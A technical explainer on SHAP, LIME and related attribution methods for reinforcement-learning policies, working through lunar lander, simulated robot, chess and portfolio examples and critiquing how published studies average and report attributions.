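1. Run the trained policy and record every state together with the action taken there. The authors recorded 1,000 episodes per environment. For Atari games a network first reduces the images to 16 numbers, while the lander's eight inputs need no such step.
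2. Compute SHAP values for the recorded states.
3. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the recorded pairs of state and action.
4. Let each fitted model control the environment, and measure its return and how often it agrees with the original policy.

Step 3 does not use the SHAP values from step 2, so a copy that lands well is not evidence that those values are correct.

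The lander policies were trained with DQN, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). The PPO and A2C policies output action probabilities. Vertical velocity had the largest SHAP values for all three algorithms, followed by height for PPO and DQN and horizontal position for A2C.

### One state, four commands

The logistic regression that copies the PPO policy has one linear formula per command. For the main engine it is

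$$z_2=-3.41-4.62x-11.5y+5.91v_x-61.9v_y+3.86\theta-7.75\omega-1.32c_L-0.984c_R ,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the position, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the velocities, $\theta$ the tilt, $\omega$ the rate of rotation, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ the leg contacts. Vertical velocity is negative when the lander is falling, so its coefficient of −61.9 means that a faster fall raises the main engine's score.

In the paper's example, the lander is at a height of 0.63 and falling at 0.205, in the environment's own units. The four logits are −1.93, 0.82, 0.50 and 0.62. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax function first raises $e$ to each logit, which gives 0.145, 2.271, 1.649 and 1.859. It then divides each by their total, 5.923, to get about 0.02, 0.38, 0.28 and 0.31. (The paper prints 0.03 for the first.) The copy's most probable command is to fire the left engine, at 0.38 compared with 0.31 for the next most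 probable.

To get SHAP values for this state, we need background data. The simplest choice is a single background state, identical except that the lander is falling at 0.105. All the other inputs then get zero, because replacing them changes nothing, and vertical velocity gets the entire difference between the two outputs.

| Command | Logit | Probability | Attribution of vertical velocity, logit | Attribution of vertical velocity, probability |
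|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1.93 | 0.02 | −3.71 | −0.26 |
| Left engine | 0.82 | 0.38 | −1.47 | −0.09 |
| Main engine | 0.50 | 0.28 | +6.19 | +0.28 |
| Right engine | 0.62 | 0.31 | −1.01 | +0.07 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | | | 3.10 | 0.17 |

For the right engine, the logit and probability attributions have opposite signs. The faster fall lowers the right engine's logit by 1.01, but it lowers the logits for doing nothing and for the left engine by more, and the right engine ends up with a larger share of the probability. Both attributions are correct, but the one for the probability shows whether the fall makes the right engine more likely, because a logit affects behaviour only relative to the other logits.

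The zeros in the row of averages are no accident. As with the vehicle's left and right turns, each input's attributions for the probabilities cancel, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \phi_i(\pi_a)=\phi_i\Bigl(\sum_a \pi_a\Bigr)=\phi_i(1)=0 .$$

Vertical velocity moves more than a quarter of the probability from doing nothing to firing the main engine, but a signed average over the commands hides this. An engineer who averages the four sets of SHAP values into one chart will see only zeros for every input, apart from rounding and sampling errors. The same would happen with any policy that has discrete actions.

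Logits don't have to behave this way, because their sum is not fixed. They do in this copy, where the four coefficients for vertical velocity are 37.1, 14.7, −61.9 and 10.1, which add up to zero. The coefficients for each of the other inputs do too, within rounding. Adding the same amount to all four coefficients would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a fit that penalises large coefficients produces the set that adds up to zero. A deep policy network's logits may well share a common component.

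### Why action numbers can't be averaged

The average of the left and right engines' numbers is the main engine's number, so SHAP values for the command number are meaningless.

The table above shows how arbitrary the result is. If the explained output is the average command number, vertical velocity gets each command's number times its attribution for that command's probability, added up:

$$0(-0.259)+1(-0.089)+2(0.278)+3(0.070)=0.68 .$$

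Swapping the numbers of "do nothing" and "main engine" changes the attribution of vertical velocity to −0.40. Numbering the commands in the order left, main, nothing, right changes it to −0.03. The lander behaves identically under all three numberings, and vertical velocity is the only input that affects its behavior, so the attribution in the third case is tiny only because of how the commands are numbered.

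Averaging action numbers gives a meaningful result when there are only two actions. If the actions are numbered 0 and 1, the average is the probability of action 1. If they are numbered −1 and 1, it is the probability of action 1 minus the probability of action −1. This may be why averaging continued in work that began with two-action tasks. Qian and colleagues give two formulas for their SHAP step, and the one for deterministic policies averages the actions, which Beechey and colleagues had ruled out for discrete actions.

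The linear regressions in ReShap also treat command numbers as quantities, which causes problems when a regression has to fly the lander. The regression predicts a command number, and the software rounds it to the nearest command. In one example state, the prediction for the PPO policy is 2.02, so the main engine fires. A prediction that moves smoothly from 1 (left engine) to 3 (right engine) has to pass through 2, so the main engine fires in between. ReShap calls the regression "ill-posed". The returns below are percentages of the original policy's return.

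| Copy | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.1% | 44.9% | 198.4% |
| Decision tree | 81.8% | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| Linear regression on command numbers | −258.1% | −598.8% | −1471.0% |

Linear regression fails for all three policies. It also scored essentially nothing in the Atari game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, whereas the decision trees there kept 98.9% of the DQN policy's return and 102.7% of the PPO policy's. The A2C agents on Atari can't be used for this comparison because each one repeated a single action.

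The figures for DQN are harder to interpret. The tree agreed with the original policy in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned less than half the original return and the logistic regression earned nearly twice the original. The paper uses return as its main measure of a copy, which makes sense if the copy will replace the policy. Return is a poor measure of how well a copy explains the policy, because a copy that earns nearly twice the return must be acting differently. The A2C and DQN landers also earned lower returns than the PPO lander, and a small difference can be a large percentage of a low return.

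The 99.1% for PPO is more informative, because a policy whose logits are linear in the eight inputs can apparently land about as well as the network. The network may still weigh its inputs differently, since two models can agree on nearly every command while relying on different correlated inputs.

### Saturation

Softmax probabilities change very little when one action is far ahead. With only two actions, the probability of the preferred one depends on the gap $g$ between the logits:

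$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dg}=p(1-p).$$

The slope is largest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.25, and it approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

| Gap between the logits | Probability of the preferred action | Change in gap | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 6 | From 0.9997 to 0.9975 | −2 | About −0.002 |
| From 1 to −1 | From 0.73 to 0.27 | −2 | About −0.46 |

An input that lowers the gap by 2 has the same effect on the logits in both rows, but its effect on the probability is more than 200 times larger in the second row. Someone who explains the probability in the first row will see a tiny attribution and may wrongly conclude that the policy ignores the input.

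The logit gap is better for finding functional dependence, but the probabilities are also informative because they are closer to behavioural reliance. If the agent always takes the most probable action, reducing the logit gap from 8 to 6 doesn't change what it does. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, it takes the less likely action in about 25 of every 10,000 steps instead of about 3. That could matter if the action is dangerous, but usually nobody would notice.

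Saturation affects LIME more easily than SHAP, as it did with the pendulum's motor. If the logistic copy of the PPO lander can choose only between the main engine and the left engine, the gap between their logits changes by 76.6 per unit of vertical velocity. When that gap is 8, each engine's probability changes by only about 0.0003 per unit of gap, or 0.026 per unit of vertical velocity. All the LIME coefficients shrink by the same factor, so every input looks unimportant wherever the policy is confident.

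If the main engine's probability is 0.9997 in one state and averages 0.3 over the background data, the SHAP values for that state must add up to about 0.7, so they can't all be tiny. They will all be tiny if the probability stays near 1 whatever values SHAP substitutes for the missing inputs. An engineer who sees tiny SHAP values for a probability should compare the baseline output with the output in that state, then repeat the SHAP calculation for the logits.

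### Why this engine and not that one

People often want to know why an agent did one thing when they expected another. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that answers to "why not" questions should compare the actual action with the one the person expected. For SHAP and LIME, this means explaining the difference between the outputs for those two actions.

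For a policy with probabilities, the natural choice is the difference between two logits, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} .$$

The difference between two actions' logits doesn't saturate, and anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out of it. In the lander example, vertical velocity gets an attribution of $6.19-(-1.47)=7.66$ for the main engine over the left engine, so the faster fall multiplies the odds of the main engine over the left by about 2,100. For the left engine over the right engine, its attribution is only $-1.47-(-1.01)=-0.46$. The speed of the fall therefore matters a great deal in explaining why the main engine didn't fire, but not very much in explaining why the left engine fired instead of the right.

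For a DQN the corresponding output is the difference between two Q-values. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain $Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)$, where $a^*$ is the best action and $a$ is an alternative, or its average over all alternatives, and call the resulting attributions counterfactual Shapley values. A second version compares the values of the states that the two actions lead to.

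One of their examples is a small grid where moving right is always best. In three squares of the same column, with the same predicted return, the ordinary Shapley values of the two coordinates were (3.2, 5.8), (4.3, 4.8) and (5.5, 3.5). Each pair adds up to about 9, but the second coordinate has the larger value only in the first two squares. Comparing moving right with the second-best action gave (0, 2), (0, 2) and (−1.2, 3.2). The second coordinate, which changes when the agent moves right, now has the larger value in every square, so the comparison explains more clearly why the agent moves right.

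These values can all be calculated from the separate tables for each action. By linearity, the attribution for the difference between two outputs is the difference between their attributions, and readers can check this in the paper's own results. Subtracting one action's table from another's is therefore enough to explain why an agent prefers one action to the other, provided both tables treat missing inputs in the same way, although Shi and colleagues criticise earlier Shapley methods for being unable to explain such preferences.

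Their own method for handling missing inputs takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate policy for every subset of the inputs, which would be 256 policies for the lander. Beechey's group objected to this approach in general because the attributions then describe agents other than the one under study.

Averaging over the alternatives can also hide an input's influence. In the central square of the grid, the first coordinate gets 1.1, −1.2 and 0.0 against the three alternatives, and the average is −0.1. In a state of the Taxi environment where the best action is to pick up a passenger, the taxi's first coordinate gets −0.1 against the second-best action and −4.0 against the fifth-best. The four attributions against the fifth-best action add up to −5.7, which is odd because the sum should be positive when the best action is compared with a worse one. Either the difference between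 the two actions was far from zero with no inputs known, although the paper assumes it was zero, or the values contain errors.

One can also make the comparison by changing the background data instead of the explained output. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) fills in missing inputs with values from examples that led to a different result. For the lander, one could explain the left engine's probability using only background states in which the main engine fired. The SHAP values would then show what distinguishes this state from those. Shi's group uses a different method with a similar name, and the two can give different results.

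An older approach to the same problem came from saliency maps. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Explain Your Move* that maps based on raw changes in Q-values highlight inputs that affect every action alike. In one of their chess positions, White plays a bishop move that traps two black pieces. The white queen has no part in the trap, but removing the queen makes White's position much worse whatever the move. The bishop move's Q-value therefore changes a lot, and the map highlights the queen.

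Their method, SARFA, changes one input at a time and applies the softmax function to the Q-values before and after. The drop in the chosen action's share is $\Delta p$. A uniform loss leaves the shares unchanged, so the queen gets a low score. SARFA then measures how much the shares among the other actions have shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The final score combines the two:

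$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

SARFA's score is low if $\Delta p$ is small or if the Q-values of the other actions have changed a lot relative to one another. The reason for the second condition is a black pawn in the same position. Removing the pawn makes a different bishop move better without affecting the move White played, so SARFA treats the pawn as irrelevant. But if someone asks why White didn't play the other bishop move, the pawn is a large part of the answer. The difference between the two moves' Q-values would give the pawn credit, while SARFA deliberately reduces its score.

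SARFA scores also saturate, because they are computed with a softmax. With two actions, if the gap in Q-values falls from 8 to 6, the score is about 0.004. If all the rewards are divided by ten, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the score is about 0.085, even though an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value behaves the same way in both cases.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps by giving forty fairly strong chess players fifteen puzzles each. Players solved 72.41% of the puzzles with SARFA maps and 56.67% without any map. With two earlier, unfocused kinds of map, they solved only 40.84% and 24.60%, which was worse than having no map. The study measured how well the maps helped players find the right move, which is not quite the same as whether the maps show what the chess program relied on.

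### Reporting four commands together

Beechey and colleagues point out that a model with several outputs has a separate set of Shapley values for each output. The safest report is therefore one table per command, or one table with a column for each command. For the lander, that is 32 numbers per state, which is still readable. The example below uses the coefficients of the logistic copy of the PPO policy, in logits per unit of each input.

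| Input | Do nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine | Sum | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical velocity | 37.1 | 14.7 | −61.9 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Horizontal velocity | −3.27 | 18.3 | 5.91 | −20.9 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Tilt | −4.07 | −41.9 | 3.86 | 42.1 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

The columns show that tilt mostly affects the choice between the left and right engines, while vertical velocity mostly determines whether the main engine fires. The mean absolute value across actions doesn't show this difference, but it does prevent positive and negative attributions from canceling out. It is a reasonable summary when there are too many actions for separate columns, and the separate tables can go in an appendix. The maximum absolute value is also useful in that case, because an input that affects only two of 18 actions will have a low mean. If the summary covers many states,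 absolute values must also be taken before averaging over states.

For logits, the average of the four should be subtracted from each one in every state before taking absolute values, so that only the differences between commands remain. Otherwise, an input that raises all the logits equally would look important.

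## Simulated robots with several continuous actions

The lunar lander also comes in a version with continuous actions. The agent sets two numbers at every step instead of picking one of four commands. One number controls the thrust of the main engine and the other controls the side engines. Thrusts, unlike command numbers, can be meaningfully averaged. But the agent takes two actions at once, and a legged robot with several motors takes up to eight.

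Engelhardt and colleagues presented their study of SHAP on such agents in July 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated it, although later papers are relevant to parts of it. The study covers the lander and five simulated robots that must move forward as fast as possible.

| Task | What the agent controls | Inputs | Actions | Algorithm | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Spacecraft with two thrust settings | 8 | 2 | TQC | 279 |
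| Swimmer | Chain of segments with two rotors | 8 | 2 | TD3 | 354 |
| Hopper | One-legged robot | 11 | 3 | TQC | 3,660 |
| Walker2d | Two-legged robot | 17 | 6 | TD3 | 4,470 |
| HalfCheetah | Flat, two-legged cheetah | 17 | 6 | TQC | 12,098 |
| Ant | Four-legged robot | 27 | 8 | TD3 | 5,967 |

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) and TQC (truncated quantile critics) are standard algorithms for training agents with continuous actions. Both train a policy network and separate networks that estimate returns. The study applied SHAP only to the policy network. It used one trained agent per task, so its results describe six particular agents.

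### One set of attributions per motor

SHAP explains one number at a time, so each motor has its own baseline output and its own set of attributions. This makes 16 attributions per state for Swimmer and 102 for Walker2d. These sets can differ greatly. In Swimmer, the sideways velocity of the front tip had the largest effect of any input on the first rotor and hardly any on the second. The angle of the second rotor mattered a lot for the second rotor and much less for the first. An engineer who looked only at the second rotor might wrongly conclude that the agent barely uses the tip's velocity.

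Torques have no fixed total, so the attributions for different motors don't have to cancel, unlike those for the lander's four probabilities. Averaging the signed attributions can still hide large effects.

Continuous actions can also produce misleading charts over time. Swimmer's first rotor switches quickly between strong positive and strong negative actions, and the SHAP value of the tip's velocity jumps along with it. Engelhardt and colleagues warn against reading such a jump as a sudden change in the input's importance, because the SHAP values in each state must add up to the action minus the average action. When the action changes sign, a large attribution usually has to change sign too, and the input matters a great deal before and after the jump. The attributions may all be small as the action passes through its average, but this doesn't mean that the agent has stopped using its inputs.

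### Combining the motors

For a single ranking of the inputs, Engelhardt's group first averages the absolute SHAP values of input $j$ over $N$ states, separately for each action dimension $a$:

$$\mathrm{FI}_{j,a}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_{j,a}^{(n)}\bigr| .$$

They then divide by $\sigma_a$, the standard deviation of that action over the recorded states, and average over all $A$ action dimensions:

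$$\mathrm{FI}_j=\frac1A\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{\mathrm{FI}_{j,a}}{\sigma_a} .$$

The division stops a strong motor from drowning out a weak one.

Suppose a robot leg has a hip motor and an ankle motor, and its inputs are tilt $x_1$ and speed $x_2$. Each input is −1 or 1 equally often, independently of the other. The hip torque is $8x_1+6x_2$ and the ankle torque is $0.05x_1+0.12x_2$. Both inputs average zero, so by the rule for linear policies the SHAP values for the hip are ±8 for tilt and ±6 for speed. The standard deviation of the torque is $\sqrt{8^2+6^2}=10$ for the hip and $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.12^2}=0.13$ for the ankle.

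| Input | Hip | Ankle | Plain average | Hip divided by 10 | Ankle divided by 0.13 | Combined importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 8 | 0.05 | 4.03 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Speed | 6 | 0.12 | 3.06 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The plain average ranks tilt first because the hip's torques are so much larger. Dividing by each joint's standard deviation puts speed first. Making the ankle's torques another thousand times smaller would not change the combined importances, so an ankle that barely moves counts as much as a hip that produces almost all the torque. If the ankle never moved, its SHAP values and standard deviation would both be zero, and the formula would be undefined because it would divide zero by zero.

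The division becomes unstable when a motor hardly moves in the recorded states but the network's output changes strongly in the artificial states that SHAP creates. For example, in the gripper with two contact sensors and a torque of $10(X_2-X_1)$, marginal replacement always gives each sensor a SHAP value of about 5 in size. If the sensors differ in one of 1,000 recorded states, the torque's standard deviation is about 0.32, and each sensor's importance for this motor is 15.8. If they differ in four states, the importance halves to 7.9, although the policy is the same.

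This may not affect these six tasks much, since a robot running at full speed probably moves all its motors. It is more of a concern for a robot that stands still, because good feedback control can keep the robot so close to its target that the motors make only tiny corrections, which makes the attributions small too.

It therefore makes sense to list each motor's standard deviation next to the combined importance. A fixed scale, such as the motor's maximum torque, avoids the instability. With maximum torques of 20 for the hip and 2 for the ankle, the leg's combined importances would be 0.21 for tilt and 0.18 for speed, so tilt comes first again. Neither ranking is right in general, because a small ankle torque may keep the robot upright.

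*PRISM* (2026), a paper on motor control, also does not use the standard deviation. It removes learned features from a fixed policy and measures how much the actions change. For a humanoid robot, it measures the length of the change in the whole vector of joint targets. Removing one feature gave a change of 0.057 radians (about 3 degrees), and removing another gave 0.025 radians (about 1.5 degrees). An engineer can judge whether 3 degrees matters for a given joint, but would find that hard with a number in standard deviations.

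Averaging over motors also makes a specialised input look unimportant. Suppose an input completely determines one of Ant's eight motors and has no effect on the others. Its mean absolute SHAP value for that motor can't exceed the motor's standard deviation, so its combined importance is at most 1/8, or 0.125. An input that weakly affects every motor could easily score the same.

Averaging over time has a similar effect. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) splits HalfCheetah's stride into ten phases and gives each phase its own table of inputs and joints. In one phase, the torso's height, its vertical velocity and the thigh angles strongly influence the joints, which the paper interprets as fine control of the front leg for a stable landing. The attributions come from a simpler model fitted to the policy, which doesn't perfectly reproduce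 the sharp torque spikes at impact, so they are less direct evidence than SHAP values computed on the policy itself. The separate tables are still useful because an input that matters only at landing would score low in an average over the whole stride.

### How much background data SHAP needs

KernelSHAP takes longer with a larger background set. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) reports that the SHAP documentation suggests 100 random samples, while published studies have used other sizes.

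Engelhardt and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 background states, either drawn at random or taken as the centres of k-means clusters. For each size, they calculated SHAP values in the same 1,000 states and compared them with values based on 1,000 background states, which served as an approximate ground truth. They divided all values by the standard deviation of the action, measured the root mean squared error over all inputs and actions, and repeated each run five times.

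The errors followed power laws in the number of background states, $N_b$. For Hopper, the fitted error was $0.5\,N_b^{-0.51}$ with random sampling and $0.38\,N_b^{-0.71}$ with clustering. The table gives the errors calculated from the fitted curves.

| Task | 5 states, sampling | 5 states, clustering | 100 states, sampling | 100 states, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
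| Swimmer | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

With random sampling, the exponents are all close to −0.5, so using four times as many background states halves the error. The error of an average normally shrinks at this rate, and *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that SHAP values are the average of the values calculated against each background state separately. With only one background state there is no averaging, so every attribution depends on one arbitrary moment in an episode. In the study's charts, only the values based on a single state looked clearly different from the rest.

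Five or more background states are enough by the paper's criterion, which requires the error to be well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. This criterion is reasonable for finding the most important inputs, but it is less useful for judging tiny attributions because the large ones determine most of the spread. With five clustered states, the typical error for Hopper is 0.12, more than twice an attribution of 0.05.

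The errors of small attributions may well be smaller than this average. For a linear policy, a background set with the wrong average for an input causes an error proportional to that input's weight, so an input with zero weight gets an attribution of exactly zero with any background set. A deep network may not follow this pattern, and the safest check is to repeat the calculation with several background sets and see how much each input's attribution varies.

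Clustering was better than sampling in all six tasks and took seconds or minutes, while computing the SHAP values took up to several hours. The evidence for clustering is weaker for other kinds of model. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 50 datasets for ordinary prediction tasks. A clustering method close to k-means did not represent the data consistently better than random sampling and often led to larger errors in the explanations. Kernel thinning, which selects a subset whose overall distribution matches the full data, reduced the error of KernelSHAP by about 20% to 40% compared with random sampling.

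Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that using k-means to summarise the background data makes SHAP values more consistent from run to run, but not necessarily more accurate. On a credit dataset, with a background size of 100, SHAP values computed with k-means were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-dataset values as those computed with random rows. Cluster centres differ from the original data, so SHAP may consistently give slightly different values, and repeating the run won't reveal this.

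The disagreement may come from differences between the models. A robot's policy is often fairly smooth, so its output at the centre of a cluster is close to its average output over the cluster. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its value at the centre can be far from the average. Comparing clustered and random background sets on a few hundred states takes little computation and would show whether the choice matters for a given policy.

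### Withholding one input at a time

Engelhardt and colleagues compared SHAP importance with the effect of blinding on the return. Blinding is one of several tests of whether an agent relies on an input.

1. Run the agent for ten episodes and build a background set of 1,000 states.
2. Draw 1,000 states from ten other episodes, calculate their SHAP values, and combine them into one importance per input.
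3. Replace one input by its average over those 1,000 states and run the agent for 100 episodes.
4. Do the same for every other input, then calculate the correlation between the importances and the average returns.

The six tasks have 88 inputs in total, so the experiment took 8,800 blinded episodes. A negative correlation means the return tends to be lower when the withheld input is more important.

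| Task | Inputs | Correlation | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

SHAP importance is a good guide to the return for Swimmer and the lander. There is also a trend for Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, but in many cases a less important input caused a larger loss. Each correlation also uses few points. With 17 inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval for HalfCheetah runs from about −0.81 to −0.07, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The paper calls SHAP a valuable tool because most of the correlations are significant, but it also advises caution in interpreting the importances. That caution seems more relevant to anyone who wants to dismiss an input because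 its attribution is small.

The average return can also hide large differences between episodes. When the agent can't observe the angle of the swimmer's front tip, some episodes go very well and others very badly. The paper explains that the rear rotor has to move to the opposite side from the tip. The agent still observes how fast the tip is turning, but this speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent has to guess which side the tip is on. If it guesses wrong, the swimmer stops completely.

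Some robots lost a lot of return without an apparently unimportant input. In videos of these episodes, the robot always fell over (the ant, for example, ended up on its back) or left the range of states that the simulator counts as healthy, which ended the episode early.

### Hopper

Hopper's SHAP importances differ widely, but the return falls to almost the same low level whichever of the 11 inputs is missing. An input with a small effect on Hopper's motors can therefore be essential to this agent's return. The result doesn't show that SHAP ranked the inputs' effects on the motors wrongly, because a correlation needs variation in both quantities and the returns hardly vary.

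Engelhardt's group offers two speculative explanations. One is that SHAP cannot handle interactions between inputs. The other is that surprising breakdowns are more likely in unstable tasks, where a robot can suddenly and irreversibly fall, as Hopper can but Swimmer cannot.

A small calculation shows how instability could have this effect. Suppose a missing input causes a constant error that adds 0.001 radians to a robot's lean at every step. If the lean also grows by 10% per step, it reaches

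$$0.001\times\frac{1.1^{50}-1}{0.1}\approx 1.16$$

radians after 50 steps, which is about 67 degrees. If the lean instead shrinks by 10% per step, it never exceeds 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. The error in the action is equally tiny in both cases, and so is the attribution, but only the first robot falls.

Instability can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the order of the other tasks. Walker2d ends an episode when the robot falls, yet its correlation is stronger than that of HalfCheetah, which has no such rule. But each task has so few inputs that the difference between those two correlations could be due to chance.

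The explanation from interactions is harder to assess. Shapley values include the effects of interactions, but they divide the effect of a combination among its inputs, so the values don't show that the inputs worked together. Even a complete account of interactions in the motor commands would leave out what a wrong command does to the robot.

Blinding may also exaggerate how much the Hopper network depends on each input. Combining an average foot angle with the real values of the other ten inputs can produce states that did not occur in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raises a similar problem with replacement values for image classifiers.

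The authors therefore trained new Hopper agents, each with one input fixed at zero throughout training and testing. These agents did far better than the blinded ones. None matched the original agent's 3,660, but most reached around 3,000 or more, over 80% of it. The exceptions were the agents without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's rate of rotation.

The original agent thus depends on all 11 inputs, but for most of them, it is possible to hop reasonably well with just that one input missing. The new returns had a correlation of 0.205 with the original importances. The authors expected no correlation, because the importances describe a network that learned to use every input.

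*Observation Space Matters* (2020) randomly dropped inputs while training a Hopper policy, so that the policy would cope better when an input was missing in a later test. The average reward fell from 2,685 at a dropout rate of 1% to 688 at 30%. At low rates, however, the policy was less robust to missing inputs, which made it harder to tell which inputs mattered, and the paper settled on a rate of 10%.

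A policy can also ignore an input that would be useful, which is the opposite of the Hopper result. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that copies recorded movements using two encodings of the movement. Shuffling the first encoding left the average joint error at 0.204 radians, while shuffling the second raised it to 0.223 radians, the same as shuffling both. The policy therefore gets practically nothing from the first encoding, even though a policy trained with only that encoding can follow the movements.

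### Inputs that are harmless to lose one at a time

Engelhardt and colleagues also withheld several inputs together, choosing ones that had done little harm when withheld individually. Performance often broke down completely. An engineer therefore can't assume that an agent can do without a group of inputs just because it can do without each one individually.

Redundant sensors can cause this. Suppose a vehicle has two obstacle sensors, and both read 1 in the 40% of states with an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The vehicle brakes when the two readings add up to more than 1. If one sensor is stuck at its average of 0.4, the total is 1.4 with an obstacle and 0.4 without, so the vehicle still brakes correctly. If both are stuck at 0.4, the total is always 0.8 and the vehicle never brakes.

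SHAP does better than single blinding in this case. With an obstacle ahead, the vehicle brakes with probability 1, compared with a baseline of 0.4. With marginal replacement, knowing only one sensor leaves the probability at 0.4, because the other sensor's reading comes from a random state. Each sensor's attribution is

$$\phi=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.4-0.4)+(1-0.4)\bigr]=0.3 .$$

Both sensors have attributions clearly above zero, even though losing either one alone changes nothing. When SHAP and blinding disagree, blinding may have failed to detect a sensor's contribution.

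Testing inputs in combination quickly requires a large number of episodes. Ant has 351 pairs of inputs, which would take 35,100 episodes at 100 per pair. Exact Shapley values for the return would require testing every subset of inputs, which for Hopper alone means 2,048 subsets and over 200,000 episodes. Engelhardt's group left attributions for the return to future work because of the computing they require. Beechey and Şimşek have since found an approximation that needs less computing, but they tested it only in games with discrete actions.

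Removing several inputs at once is much less risky if the agent is trained without them. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) ranked nine kinds of sensor feedback in a legged robot and trained new policies on only the most important ones. On rubble not used in training, these policies achieved 96.8% of the full policies' performance in recovering balance, 101.3% in trotting and 96.1% in bounding.

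## A portfolio agent explained with both SHAP and LIME

A portfolio agent decides what fraction of its money to put into each asset, and the fractions must add up to one. If it buys more Apple stock, it has to hold less of something else, whereas a robot can raise the torque of one motor without lowering the others. An attribution for one asset may therefore reflect a change in how much the agent allocates to another. The fractions are also small numbers, so their attributions tend to be small too.

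Studies of reinforcement-learning policies rarely use LIME. *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca, 2025) is an exception, applying both SHAP and LIME to one investing agent, along with a general ranking of its inputs.

### The agent and the explained output

The agent divides its money among Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, Sony, Visa and cash. Its action is six portfolio weights, the fractions of its money in each asset. Its 20 inputs are the opening, high, low and closing prices of the five stocks. The agent was trained with PPO on prices from 2015 and 2016 and tested on prices from 2017.

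They divided each stock's prices by its closing price on the last day of the dataset. If that description is literally accurate, the inputs gave the agent information about the future. An input of 0.80 means that the stock will gain 25% by the last day, because 1/0.80 = 1.25, which nobody trading in 2017 could have known. They found that Apple's closing price was the most important input and attribute this to Apple's leading position in the market, but the leak of future prices could be another reason.

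The authors computed the SHAP values for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), not for the agent's network. They trained the forest on stored pairs of states and actions, and don't report how closely it reproduces the agent's portfolio weights. They write that they stored the pairs during training, when a PPO agent is still changing and chooses its actions partly at random. If the forest learned from those pairs, it imitates a mixture of early and late versions of the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) avoids this problem by applying DeepSHAP directly to the policy network's stock weights.

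The units are also uncertain. The paper describes the explained output as Apple's weight but calls the baseline output "the logit". The choice of unit greatly affects the size of the attributions. If six assets have equal logits and a softmax turns them into weights, each asset gets 1/6, or 0.167. Raising Apple's logit by 0.28 raises its weight to 0.21, so the same change is 0.28 measured in logits and 0.043 measured in weight.

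### The published attributions

| Method | What it explains | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The agent's decisions overall | Apple's closing price first, Adobe's opening price second, Adobe's high price last |
| SHAP | Apple's weight | Charts of positive and negative contributions, with no values in the text |
| LIME | Apple's weight of 0.21 in one state | Positive: Visa's high, Alibaba's close, Apple's open, Adobe's close, Alibaba's low |
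| LIME | Adobe's weight of 0.16 in one state | Positive: Visa's low, Alibaba's open. Negative: Apple's low and high |

The only numbers attached to individual inputs are 1.02 for Visa's high price and 0.96 for Alibaba's closing price, both from the LIME explanation of Apple's weight. The journal article calls them contributions, which can hardly be right. They add up to 1.98, and the article reports no significant negative contributions. The linear model would therefore need a constant term of about −1.8 or less to produce a weight of 0.21. *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint by the same authors, describes 1.02 and 0.96 as the values of the inputs. That makes sense, since the inputs are prices divided by a later price of the same stock, and these ratios are usually close to 1.

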